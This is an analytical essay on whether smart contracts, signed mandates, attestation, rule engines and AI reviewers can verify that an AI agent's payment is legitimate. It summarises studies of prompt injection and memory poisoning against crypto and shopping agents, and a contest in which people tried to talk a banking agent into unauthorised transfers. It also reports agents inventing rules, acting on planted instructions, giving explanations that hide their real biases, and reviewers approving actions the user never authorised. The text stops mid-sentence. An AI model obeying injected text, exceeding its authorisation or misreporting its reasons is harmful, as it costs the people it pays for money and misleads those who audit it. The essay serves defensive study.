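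Kota attributes the poor result after debate to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the counts don't really support this. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The models in the debate runs were already less accurate before they read each other's arguments. When all three agreed at that stage, they were right 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent in the independent runs. Some other difference between the runs probably caused most of the drop.

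Disagreement among the independent models was a useful warning sign. They were right on 97.87 percent of the 563 questions where they all agreed and their average confidence was high, but accuracy was only 57.8 percent when they split two to one. Kota proposes settling the confident, unanimous cases automatically and sending the rest, just over half of the questions, to people. However, Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy on new ones might be lower.

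Some mistakes began when the search failed to find the needed facts. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. In another case, the sources contained only old forecasts of a stock index, and the models took the lack of actual prices as a sign that the index had not reached the target.

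The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones would probably reason better, and they could keep searching until they found the announcement about Powell. But searching can't establish whether the cleaners came if nobody recorded it. An AI oracle that treated a missing record as proof that they didn't come would reject a valid invoice whenever the badge reader broke down.

Accuracy also varied widely by type of question in other tests. Allen and colleagues report a Chainlink experiment in which GPT-4o answered 89.3 percent of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly, including 99.7 percent of those about sports. UMA's AI system was right 75 percent of the time overall, partly because it answered some questions too early. Human answers to UMA were right 98.2 percent of the time.

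Wen and colleagues looked only at disputed questions, which should be harder. Five AI models with web access agreed with UMA's final ruling in 71 to 90 percent of 259 cases. These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, who may have been wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but they describe no technical barrier to keep later reports out of the search results.

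They also asked four models to predict from a question's rules whether anyone would dispute it. Accuracy ranged from 40 to 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. A manager who drafts a rule for an AI oracle therefore can't expect a model like these to identify wording that will lead to a dispute.

In a 2025 paper, Caldarelli considers whether AI can solve the oracle problem and answers "clearly no". A model's output depends on its sources, so a false document can lead it to produce a well-argued false report. Using several models may not help if they learned from similar data, and Kota's finding of correlated errors supports this concern. Large models also have to run off the blockchain, so another oracle has to deliver the AI oracle's answer. Caldarelli concludes that AI redistributes trust but does not remove the need for it.

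That conclusion seems right, but AI could still be useful. Caldarelli cites a prototype that detected 92 percent of fraudulent data, compared with 78 percent for a conventional oracle. A model could also flag that the cleaning company's invoice lists a visit on a day when the building was closed. The manager would then rely on the model's judgment as well as the documents, and an attacker could try to fool both the manager and the model with instructions hidden in the invoice.

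### Losses from manipulated oracles

Attackers have made a great deal of money from contracts that relied on wrong numbers. In 2022, 41 oracle manipulation attacks cost decentralized finance (lending and trading services run by smart contracts) more than 400 million dollars, according to figures Kota cites. In 2025, the trading platform KiloEX lost 7.5 million dollars in an oracle attack, according to a news report Caldarelli cites.

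The 2022 attack on the trading platform Mango Markets was one of the best-known attacks of this kind. The attackers drove up the price of an asset they were using as collateral. The platform's oracle passed on the inflated price, and they borrowed far more than the collateral was really worth. In such cases, an oracle can accurately report a real market price from the right source, but that price is still a poor guide to what the collateral would fetch once the attackers stop buying.

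How much the building could lose to a false report depends on how the contract uses it. The line about badge visits adds a condition to the spending limits. If an attacker corrupts the badge data, the contract will at worst let bad payments through or block good ones, but the agent still can't spend more than 1,000 dollars a day or pay anyone who isn't on the list. A false ether price is more dangerous because the contract uses the price to calculate the limit. A false price of 250 dollars raises the real cap from 500 dollars to 5,000, so the manager should also set a fixed maximum in ether.

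### What a report adds to the contract's view

Importing facts leaves the first premise of the argument in place: the contract's decision still depends only on the transaction *t* and the on-chain state *s*. What changes is that *s* now includes a report about the off-chain context *c*. If we write this report as *r*(*c*), and *t* and the rest of *s* are the same, the contract can distinguish an honest case *c*₁ from a dishonest case *c*₂ only if

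*r*(*c*₁) ≠ *r*(*c*₂).

An accurate badge count meets this condition for the two March invoices. If the bookkeeper can edit the badge data, both reports show "four visits", and the contract again cannot tell the invoices apart.

Imperfect reports can still help. Suppose the badge data wrongly show four visits for 5 percent of forged invoices and fewer than four for 2 percent of genuine ones. The contract's miss rate and false-block rate then add up to 0.07, down from 1 without any relevant data.

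But the 5 percent was measured before money depended on the badge data. Once the contract pays 400 dollars for four badge entries, the bookkeeper has a reason to lend a badge to a friend. Pasdar and colleagues argue that an oracle is economically secure only if corrupting it costs more than an attacker could gain. Tapping a borrowed badge four times costs almost nothing, so the manager would need to base payment on a source that is harder to corrupt, such as a receptionist who signs for each visit and doesn't work for the cleaning company.

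## The user's intent and the agent's reasoning

The policy contract could use a receptionist's signature to check that the cleaners came in March, but the signature wouldn't show whether the manager wants to pay this invoice. The manager may have agreed a discount by phone, or may be withholding payment because of a broken window. Another way to deal with the two invoices is therefore to make the agent prove that the user intended the payment.

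Any payment by an agent involves four things that can differ from one another:

| | In the case of the March invoice |
|---|---|
| What the user wants | To pay a fair price, once, for cleaning that took place |
| What the user signed | Permission to pay the cleaning company up to 500 dollars for March, by 30 April |
| What the agent concluded | The invoice is genuine and unpaid |
| What the transaction does | Moves 400 dollars to the company's address |

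A contract can compare the signed permission with the transaction because both are data. It has no access to what the manager wants, and it can use the agent's conclusions only if the agent reports them.

### What a signed mandate adds

A mandate is a statement, signed by the user, of what an agent may do on the user's behalf. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for online shopping. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe the steps:

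1. Before leaving, the user reads and approves "open" mandates on a trusted screen. These set limits on the purchase and the payment, and they name the agent's public key.
2. The agent puts together an order with the merchant, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent writes "closed" mandates for exactly this order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed order and a link to the open mandate that permits it.
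4. The merchant and the company that issues the payment credential each check the signatures, the hashes and the limits. The payment goes ahead only if everything matches.

If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly.

A policy contract could make the same checks and would then avoid some of its earlier mistakes. The data would again include the word "March", which the tool call left out. If the contract marked the March mandate as used after the first payment, it would also refuse the duplicate payment that the office contract allowed. AP2 similarly requires its verifiers to reject a closed mandate that someone has already used.

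But a mandate can contain only what the user knew when signing it. If the manager signs on 1 March, the mandate is the same whether or not the cleaners later do the work. The contract's decision now depends only on *t*, *s* and the mandate *m*, which are all the same for the genuine invoice and the invented one. The manager could wait until April, ask the staff whether the cleaners came, and sign a mandate for that invoice. This would distinguish the two cases, but the manager would have made the judgment, and the agent would only make the transfer.

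The merchant's signature on the order doesn't help here either. The cleaning company is the merchant, so the bookkeeper who made up the work can sign the invoice for it.

Aviv and colleagues list eight security requirements for AP2. One requires verifiers to enforce the limits in open mandates, but it "does not assume that the encoded constraints faithfully represent the user's intent". They identified 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. Because no complete public deployment existed, they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. In their threat model, attackers cannot forge signatures but can tamper with the catalog data, tool results and messages that the agent reads before anyone signs.

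Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this on an AP2 shopping agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user asked for outdoor basketball shoes, and a malicious merchant had hidden instructions in a product description. The agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the hidden text. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the request. The mandates were still cryptographically valid. This was a small test of an older model. The user was present and could have refused the shoes, but a user who had signed an open mandate and left could not have.

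Mandates can also fail without an attacker. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized every payment and every merchant delivered, but the family didn't get the vacation they wanted. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions, such as requiring the agent to ask before making nonrefundable bookings. That condition would have prevented the flight mistake, but only if the user had thought of the problem beforehand.

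An agent given an incomplete instruction could ask the user for what is missing. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 models, using tasks that involve non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which record ownership of unique items on a blockchain. In one task, the user wants to transfer an NFT to Bob but keep the 50 dollars in stablecoins held in an account attached to it. Transferring the NFT directly would work but would also give Bob control of the money. The agent should withdraw the stablecoins first or, if the account is locked, not transfer the NFT.

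GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall scores, at 0.923 and 0.894 out of 1. In ten synthetic tasks, the right response was to ask the user about a choice that only the user could make. The two leading models each solved eight of these, but ten of the 15 models solved three or fewer. In one run, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave Bob the right to use an NFT without checking whether somebody was already renting it. The transaction was valid and very close to what the user had asked for, but it overwrote the other person's rights.

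### The TIVA proposal

Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes to verify intent on the blockchain itself. The design, called Trustless Intent Verification for Autonomous Agents (TIVA), would handle the March invoice as follows:

1. The manager gives the agent a digital identity with its own key and signs a credential that lists its general powers, such as paying for building services.
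2. The manager then either signs a mandate for a particular task or stores standing rules in a policy contract.
3. To pay, the agent calls a wallet contract that controls the funds. It attaches the mandate or relies on the standing rules.
4. If the manager wants to keep the terms private, the agent can submit a zero-knowledge proof about the mandate in place of the mandate itself.
5. The wallet contract can also demand an attestation from secure hardware that the approved agent software made the request.
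6. If every check passes, the contract pays and records a link between the payment and its authorization.

Each part establishes something different about the 400 dollars:

| Part | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and agent's signature | The manager authorized this key to pay for building services | Who is using the key |
| Signed mandate | The manager approved up to 500 dollars to this company for March | Whether the cleaners came, and whether the manager has changed their mind |
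| Policy contract | The payment is within the stored limits | Whether the company has earned it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A signed mandate exists and the payment obeys it | Everything that the mandate leaves open |
| Attestation | The approved software made the request | Whether the invoice was genuine and the software judged it well |

The zero-knowledge proof sounds as if it might reach further than the mandate, but it only hides details. With *pk* for the manager's public key and σ for a signature, it proves that

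∃ *m*, σ : verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = true and 400 ≤ limit(*m*).

The agent has a mandate signed by the manager, with a limit of at least 400 dollars. This keeps the manager's limits private, although an ordinary stablecoin transfer still reveals the amount paid.

Standing rules can be less precise than they look. One of Acharya's examples lets an agent spend 10 dollars in stablecoins per day on cloud services. A contract can enforce the dollar limit directly, but to enforce "on cloud services" it needs something like a list of cloud companies' addresses. If one of those companies also sold office chairs, the contract would let the agent buy a chair.

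Acharya also underestimates the risk of theft, arguing that a thief with the agent's key gains no authority without the user's signed credential. But the design allows the agent to store its mandates, so someone who breaks into the agent's computer could take both the key and the mandates. With standing rules, the thief wouldn't need a new signature from the manager. The policy contract's spending limits would then be the main protection until the manager revoked the agent's credential.

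Acharya assessed TIVA only qualitatively, by going through possible attacks and arguing that the design would stop them, and left building a prototype and measuring its gas costs for future work. Acharya claims that an agent cannot make a payment that the user "did not intend or permit", but also acknowledges that an agent "could still act within its allowed scope in undesirable ways" and relies on careful mandates to reduce this risk. The second statement is more accurate, because TIVA could prevent payments that the user did not permit, but it can prevent unintended ones only as far as the user has expressed their intentions as limits.

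### What attestation proves about a decision

An attestation contains a hash of the program's code, which the contract compares with an approved hash. For an AI agent, the hash would also have to cover the language model and its standing instructions, or the operator could replace them without affecting the comparison.

If everything is sound, the contract learns that

*y* = *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the approved software, *x* is the input it received and *y* is the payment request. This rules out a modified agent, and it rules out an operator who writes payment requests by hand and passes them off as the agent's. Secure hardware can also keep the agent's key away from whoever runs the machine.

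The equation still holds when *x* contains a forged invoice. The approved software reads the forgery, determines that the building owes 400 dollars and requests the payment, and the hardware signs an accurate attestation. The equation also doesn't show that *f* reasons well. A model's output varies from run to run, so it can occasionally produce a bad answer that is still authentic.

Attestation is more useful if somebody has tested *f*. Suppose the manager tried the agent on 1,000 old invoices and it caught nearly all the bad ones. The attestation would show that the same software is now handling real payments. The test result might still not hold for those payments, because the old invoices came from people who weren't trying to fool this agent.

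Acharya mentions Shade, a design in which several secure machines must all approve a transaction, so that a break-in at one machine is not enough to get it through. But if the machines all run the same model on the same forged invoice, they will probably all approve it, much as the AI oracles in Kota's test tended to fail on the same questions. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's computation would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, but it would prove the same equation.

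### When the agent's context is corrupted

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied attacks on the input *x*. They divide an agent's context at step *i* into four parts:

*x*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ, *k*, *h*ᵢ)

The agent's context *x*ᵢ consists of the user's prompts *p*, outside data *d* such as web pages, fixed knowledge *k*, and the history of earlier interactions *h*. The model assigns a probability P(*a* | *x*ᵢ) to each possible sequence of actions *a*, and the agent takes the most probable one. Its actions then change the context for the next step.

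An attacker adds a limited amount of material δ to *x*, so the agent works from *x*\* = *x* ⊕ δ and becomes likely to take an action the user never wanted. Adding δ to *p* or *d* is ordinary prompt injection, while adding it to *h* is memory injection, which can last much longer because the agent carries its history from one task to the next. A policy contract that checks only the transaction and the on-chain state cannot detect a change to any of the four parts.

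The team first attacked ElizaOS, a free framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. An agent sent 0.001 ether of real money to a stranger who had asked for it in a reply on X. ElizaOS kept the private key away from the language model, but this didn't prevent the transfer because the model only had to request it. In a second attack, on a test network, the team planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When another user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address because it used the same memory for both services.

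An allowlist of recipients would have stopped both transfers. Patlan and colleagues suggest one, but warn that it would inconvenience people who often pay new addresses and that an attacker might get the list changed.

Their benchmark, CrAIBench, has more than 150 tasks and more than 500 attack cases. The tasks cover basic transfers, trading, and work with NFTs and votes. The main experiment tested four models on 135 tasks with several steps, using 564 attacks and three sets of instructions. One set had no special warnings, another warned about suspicious content, and the third required the user's confirmation before any transaction. The trading results for two of the models show the pattern:

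| Model and instructions | Successful attacks through outside data | Successful attacks through memory | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special warnings | 75% | 96% | 68 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, warnings | 22% | 74% | 71 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 4% | 44% | 11 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no special warnings | under 1% | 74% | 74 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warnings | under 1% | 57% | 73 of 78 |
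| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | under 1% | 36% | 61 of 78 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, was almost immune to instructions in outside trading data, but attacks through its memory succeeded 55.1 percent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of task and three sets of instructions. Requiring confirmation helped, but GPT-4o then completed few ordinary tasks, perhaps because the test had no user to confirm. The researchers put the false memories directly into the agent's history, so these figures measure how often a model acts on a planted memory, not how easily an attacker can plant one.

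Training worked better than instructions. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of memory attacks reduced the success rate of 121 attacks against one-step tasks from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. The training and test attacks were of the same general type, so the protection might be weaker against a new type.

An allowlist would not have stopped some attacks in the benchmark. One turns a withdrawal into a deposit with the same service, and another changes a vote. The agent calls an approved contract in both cases, and a user who sometimes makes deposits would have approved the deposit function too. A signed mandate for this particular withdrawal would catch the change, which is an advantage over standing rules.

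The models in these tests are now old. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 model endpoints from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026, using simulated tools. In the first session, the agent found a planted document containing a false company rule and could save the rule to memory. The conversation was then wiped, and in a later session the user asked for a status email. An attack succeeded if the agent sent confidential material to the attacker.

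Seven endpoints did this in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did it in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the false rule. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 failed in one run of ten, and GPT-5.1 failed in all ten. Some good results were misleading. Three models leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they had hardly sent any email. When Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it, they leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs.

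Two other studies suggest why a manager might not notice a planted memory. In tests of several agent designs, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that agents stored the false memory in 98 percent of cases on average and acted on it in about 60 percent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that one type of memory system retrieved planted memories for 90 to 95 percent of later requests on a related subject, but for only 3 to 8 percent of unrelated ones. A false memory about bank details could therefore go unused while the building agent adjusted the heating, then be retrieved when the manager asked it to pay someone.

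### 3,505 agents trading with real money

In the DX Terminal Pro experiment, agents misread their instructions even though no one was attacking them. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for 21 days, 3,505 agents traded with their owners' ether. They could buy and sell 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies named after jokes and internet trends. Each agent traded from its own vault, a contract that held the owner's funds.

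Owners set five sliders for settings such as trade size and appetite for risk, and could add a strategy in ordinary language. They could not choose individual trades. About every five minutes, the system gave each agent fresh market data and required it to buy, sell or do nothing. All the agents used the same Qwen model. Over the 21 days, they took about 300,000 on-chain actions in 7.5 million turns, with a trading volume of about $20 million.

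Firm limits allowed the agents to swap coins but not to withdraw funds, change the owner's settings or call other contracts. Each owner capped a single trade at between 5 and 100 percent of the available ether, and capped how far the price could slip. Other checks covered the list of permitted coins and the vault's balance. Software outside the blockchain made some of these checks before submitting a trade. The sliders and written strategies, by contrast, only became part of the prompt, so the model could misread them.

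Of the transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9 percent settled. This figure excludes malformed and rejected proposals, and a settled trade would count as a success even if it went against the owner's strategy.

The owners' strategies were stored on the blockchain, but the vault contract couldn't enforce them because it had no way to interpret free text. Wishes expressed as numbers worked better. Agents with the trade-size slider at 1 spent about 2 percent of their available ether on a trade, and those with it at 5 spent about 95 percent. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform. More experienced traders may have written the more specific instructions, though, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

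In tests with simulated owners before the launch, the agents cited rules that nobody had given them, such as "Rule A", in 57 percent of sell decisions. The share fell to 3 percent after the team removed wording that sounded like law from the prompt, explained that past decisions were not precedents, and banned invented rules. Small changes to the prompt could also do harm. When a sentence about trading fees moved from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' reasoning that cited fees rose from 3 to 74 percent.

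In another test, the agents misunderstood a rule of the game. The game regularly eliminated the least valuable coin and compensated its holders. When one coin's price crashed before its elimination, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the coin could have been better. The prompt had emphasized the crash over the compensation.

Barton and colleagues don't report whether the hard limits would have stopped any of these sales. The limits would probably have let most of them through, because they apply to the coin, the size of the trade, the price and the balance, and an invented reason for selling changes none of these.

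On the third day of live trading, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45 percent) bought a coin called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they all received the same market data, and each purchase made the coin look more popular to the next agent.

Every purchase in this case was public on the blockchain, so the contracts were not missing off-chain context, but no vault had a rule that took the other vaults' activity into account. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, points out that limits set on each agent separately cannot prevent herding. A contract shared by all the vaults could have counted the purchases and paused them after, say, the first 500 in an hour. Owners might not have wanted this, since the 501st buyer would have missed a trade because of strangers' decisions.

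The researchers belong to the group that built and ran DX Terminal Pro, and much of their evidence comes from internal logs, although anyone can inspect the trades on the blockchain. They had another AI model classify the reasoning behind the sell decisions. The results come from one model in one unusual market, so the 57 percent figure in particular may be a poor guide to how often an agent that pays invoices would invent a rule.

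### Whether stated reasons can serve as evidence

A contract could require the agent to submit its reasons with each payment and record them on the ledger. Auditors would then know what explanation the agent gave at the time. But the agent writes the explanation, which may leave out what actually influenced the choice.

Barton and colleagues describe a test called MEMEbench that shows this. It rebuilt real trading situations and kept the market statistics, but rotated the coins' names. Over 18,560 calls with 383 names, models chose coins named after animals more often than other coins, but their explanations cited market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models had similar biases.

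A reader would probably have found any one of these explanations reasonable, and its market data may well have been correct. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared choices that differed in nothing but the name. A researcher can run the model again with another name, but a contract receives one proposal with one explanation. It therefore can't detect such a bias, just as it couldn't enforce the rule about flattery and the electricians.

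An agent sometimes states the right reasoning and still takes the wrong action. In a smaller experiment, Leong gave coding agents built on three OpenAI models a task that contained a planted instruction. The agents often described the instruction as suspicious but carried it out anyway. Leong identified these warnings by keyword search and treats the results as an upper bound.

An agent's stated reasons are better evidence against an action than for it. The DX Terminal Pro team found the invented rules by examining the agents' reasoning, and a sale justified by a nonexistent "Rule A" should be stopped. A reviewer that reads the agent's records could stop such a sale, but an ordinary contract could not.

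How much a sensible explanation *e* should reassure the manager depends on the ratio

P(*e* | genuine invoice) / P(*e* | forged invoice).

A ratio of 10 would strongly support paying. But if the forgery convinces the agent, the agent will give the same explanation for both payments: the invoice matches the order, the amount is normal and the building has not paid it yet. The ratio is then 1, so the explanation gives the manager no reason to trust one invoice more than the other.

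## Adding judgement: off-chain policy checks, AI reviewers and human approval

A contract that can't distinguish the genuine March invoice from the invented one doesn't have to pay both or refuse both. It can decide what it has the data for and require a second signature for the rest. The second signer could be a program that applies fixed rules off the blockchain, an AI model that reads the documents, or the manager. In the office contract, this takes two more lines:

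```
if amount > 100 or the agent has never paid this recipient:
    require the reviewer's key signed this same request
```

As with an oracle's report, the contract can verify who signed but not whether the judgment behind the signature was good.

The requirement that it be "this same request" is also hard to meet. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an order can name the merchant, the goods and the company that submits the payment, but a stablecoin's contract enforces only the fields that the wallet signed. In the paper's sample of 26,653 signed USD Coin payments on the Base network, 98.7 percent took a route that was open to anyone holding the signature. To bind the order's terms, the paper proposes building them into the number that makes each signature unique. A reviewer's signature for the cleaning company should likewise cover the invoice number as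 well as the amount and address.

A second signer can also work without a policy contract. Alqithami describes wallets that split one key among several parties. A policy service contributes its share of the key only if the transaction obeys the rules, which gives it a "cryptographic veto". This keeps the rules private, but outsiders can't tell from the blockchain whether anyone applied them.

In both arrangements, the checks have to come before the last signature. *AESP* (2026) proposes an off-chain policy engine that sets money aside from the agent's budget when the agent requests a payment. Once a signed transaction has left the signing software, the engine never returns that money to the budget, because the agent could still broadcast the transaction even if a manager cancels the payment in the engine.

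### Rules about what led to the payment

An off-chain rule engine can use the history of the agent's work, which a policy contract doesn't have. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built one called FORGE. It records the agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Users write policies in Datalog, a database language in which each rule derives one fact from others. A policy for the building's payments, adapted from their example about leaked emails, could be:

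```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), not ManagerApproved(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". Suppose the agent reads an email from a supplier, writes a note about it, and later proposes a payment based on the note. The first rule marks the email as tainted. The second passes the mark to the note and then to the payment, however many steps there are in between. The third blocks the payment unless the manager has approved it. Datalog always reaches a single answer from a finite set of facts, and FORGE can apply the rules without information about why the agent proposed the payment.

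Like Anderson's reference monitor, FORGE must intercept every relevant action. It must also record the events correctly, and the manager has to trust whoever runs it. The policy must be correct too, because the engine can't supply a condition that the policy's author left out. Even `ManagerApproved` needs a rule for when an approval stops being valid. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another rule-based guard, treats an expired or revoked approval as no approval.

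FORGE's results depend on how strict the policy is. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies with an agent that was only reminded of the user's request:

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Reminder and rules about each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |
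| Reminder and a ban on consequential actions after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Refusals can help an agent complete its task. In a test on airline customer service tasks, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, because the agent received the reason for a blocked action and could correct its mistake. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to make a decision.

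These rules would stop a payment that an outsider's email had planted, but they wouldn't distinguish between the two March invoices. Both arrive by email from the same bookkeeper, and the agent handles them the same way, so their graphs have the same shape and FORGE would either block both or allow both.

Some rules need facts that a program can only get by interpreting language, such as whether an invoice matches an order. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) lets a language model supply these facts but not make the decision. It turns each proposed action and its context into a record with a fixed set of fields. Ordinary code fills in some fields, such as whether an earlier approval is still outstanding. The language model fills in others, such as where an argument came from, by choosing from a short list of values. Fixed rules then allow or deny the action.

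Because the number of possible records is finite, a program called a solver can check the rules against all of them before anyone uses the system. It looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* such that

possible(*r*) ∧ rules(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬safe(*r*, *v*),

which would mean that the rules permit something a security requirement forbids. The developers deploy the rules only when the solver finds no such case. This establishes that the rules are sound for every record, but not that the record is true. If the model wrongly records that the forged invoice matches an order, the verified rules will approve it.

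Without ActGov, between 3.1 and 6.9 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, depending on the model, and ActGov reduced this to zero. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are less predictable, it reduced the rate from between 3.6 and 11.1 percent to at most 0.7 percent. The largest loss of useful work on AgentDyn was with DeepSeek-v4-pro, which completed 60 percent of ordinary tasks with ActGov and 76.7 percent without it. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the same model completed only 10 percent of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded, but a manager whose agent took on a new kind of work could expect many unnecessary refusals.

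Rule engines also differ in how they combine rules. In FORGE, one denial overrides any number of permissions. In *AESP*, an action passes if any of the agent's policies allows it, so adding a stricter policy changes nothing until someone removes the looser one.

### The Open Agent Passport contest

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public contest that tested a simpler rule engine, the Open Agent Passport. Software checks each tool call against a "passport", a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits. In the contest, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers.

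Attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) under a permissive policy. Under the most restrictive policy, all 879 attempts failed, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. In several sessions, the attackers persuaded the model that a transfer was legitimate, but the rule engine blocked the call.

Zero successes don't mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt independently had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 879 failures would be

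(1 − *p*)^879,

which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 0.34 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about one success in 300 attempts. The attempts probably weren't independent either, because one person could try repeatedly.

The comparison wasn't randomized. Participants chose which policy to attack, and the restrictive one drew more persistent attackers. Uchibeke also founded the company that makes the product and ran the contest.

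A bigger problem is that the paper lists the restrictive policy as having "zero capabilities" and a limit of 0 dollars, so software that applied it correctly would refuse every transfer, including the rent. The paper also describes this policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients, but it blocked every transfer that reached it. The contest is good evidence that an attacker can't disable such a check by persuading the model, but it provides no evidence that the check can tell right transfers from wrong ones. Uchibeke explicitly excludes harm within an agent's permitted scope, which would include paying the cleaning company twice.

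The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network travel time. The specification allows a third answer, "escalate", for cases that need a person's approval, but the tested software did not yet implement it.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could compare the invoice with the order and notice an email in which the company promised a discount. The best evidence on how well such reviewers work comes from coding agents, where companies already use reviewers to approve or block commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

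This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad command. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because they might contain hidden instructions. Without this information, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

A payment reviewer built this way would never see the invoice. The designer must either withhold it, which removes context the decision needs, or show it, which lets a forger try to fool the reviewer as well as the agent. If the reviewer and the agent run on similar models, the same forgery may well fool both, as the shared errors among Kota's AI oracles suggest.

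Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. These are mistakes about what the user meant, which a policy contract can't determine.

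*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. Across the tasks, the three reviewers approved between 54 and 93 percent of out-of-bounds actions.

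Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to do the detailed second stage of the review, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. More information about the files didn't help much either, because the user had never said whose files the agent could delete. Of 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result.

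When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates for the same recorded actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the requests included the rules from the start, the agents proposed nothing out of bounds in 384 new runs. The manager may therefore help most by writing down what the agent is allowed to do. An ordinary program could then apply many of the rules, because the eight statements the researchers added were precise enough to reproduce every correct label in the test.

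Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, a much better result, but the two tests measured different abilities. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the deletions in the study by Yang and colleagues would have been fine if the files had belonged to the user. A mistaken payment to the cleaning company is more like those deletions.

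False alarms also depend on the kind of action. *StepGuard* (2026) tested an AI guard for tool calls and found that 43.6 percent of the 307 false alarms it analyzed were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Every payment uses a sensitive tool, so a reviewer with this tendency could give accounts staff many false alarms.

An attacker can also try again. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of bad proposals and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

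1 − 0.9^*n*,

or 27 percent for three attempts and 88 percent for 20. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A policy contract can't count proposals that never reach it, so the reviewing software would have to enforce a similar limit.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

The manager may know things that nobody has recorded, such as the broken window or the discount agreed by phone. Samaniego and colleagues' iContracts relied on a user's confirmation for this reason. But the manager can apply that knowledge only if they understand what they are approving.

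On February 21, 2025, thieves took about 1.46 billion dollars' worth of ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The money was in a smart account made by Safe, and Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, say that at least three people had to sign each transaction. The theft went as follows:

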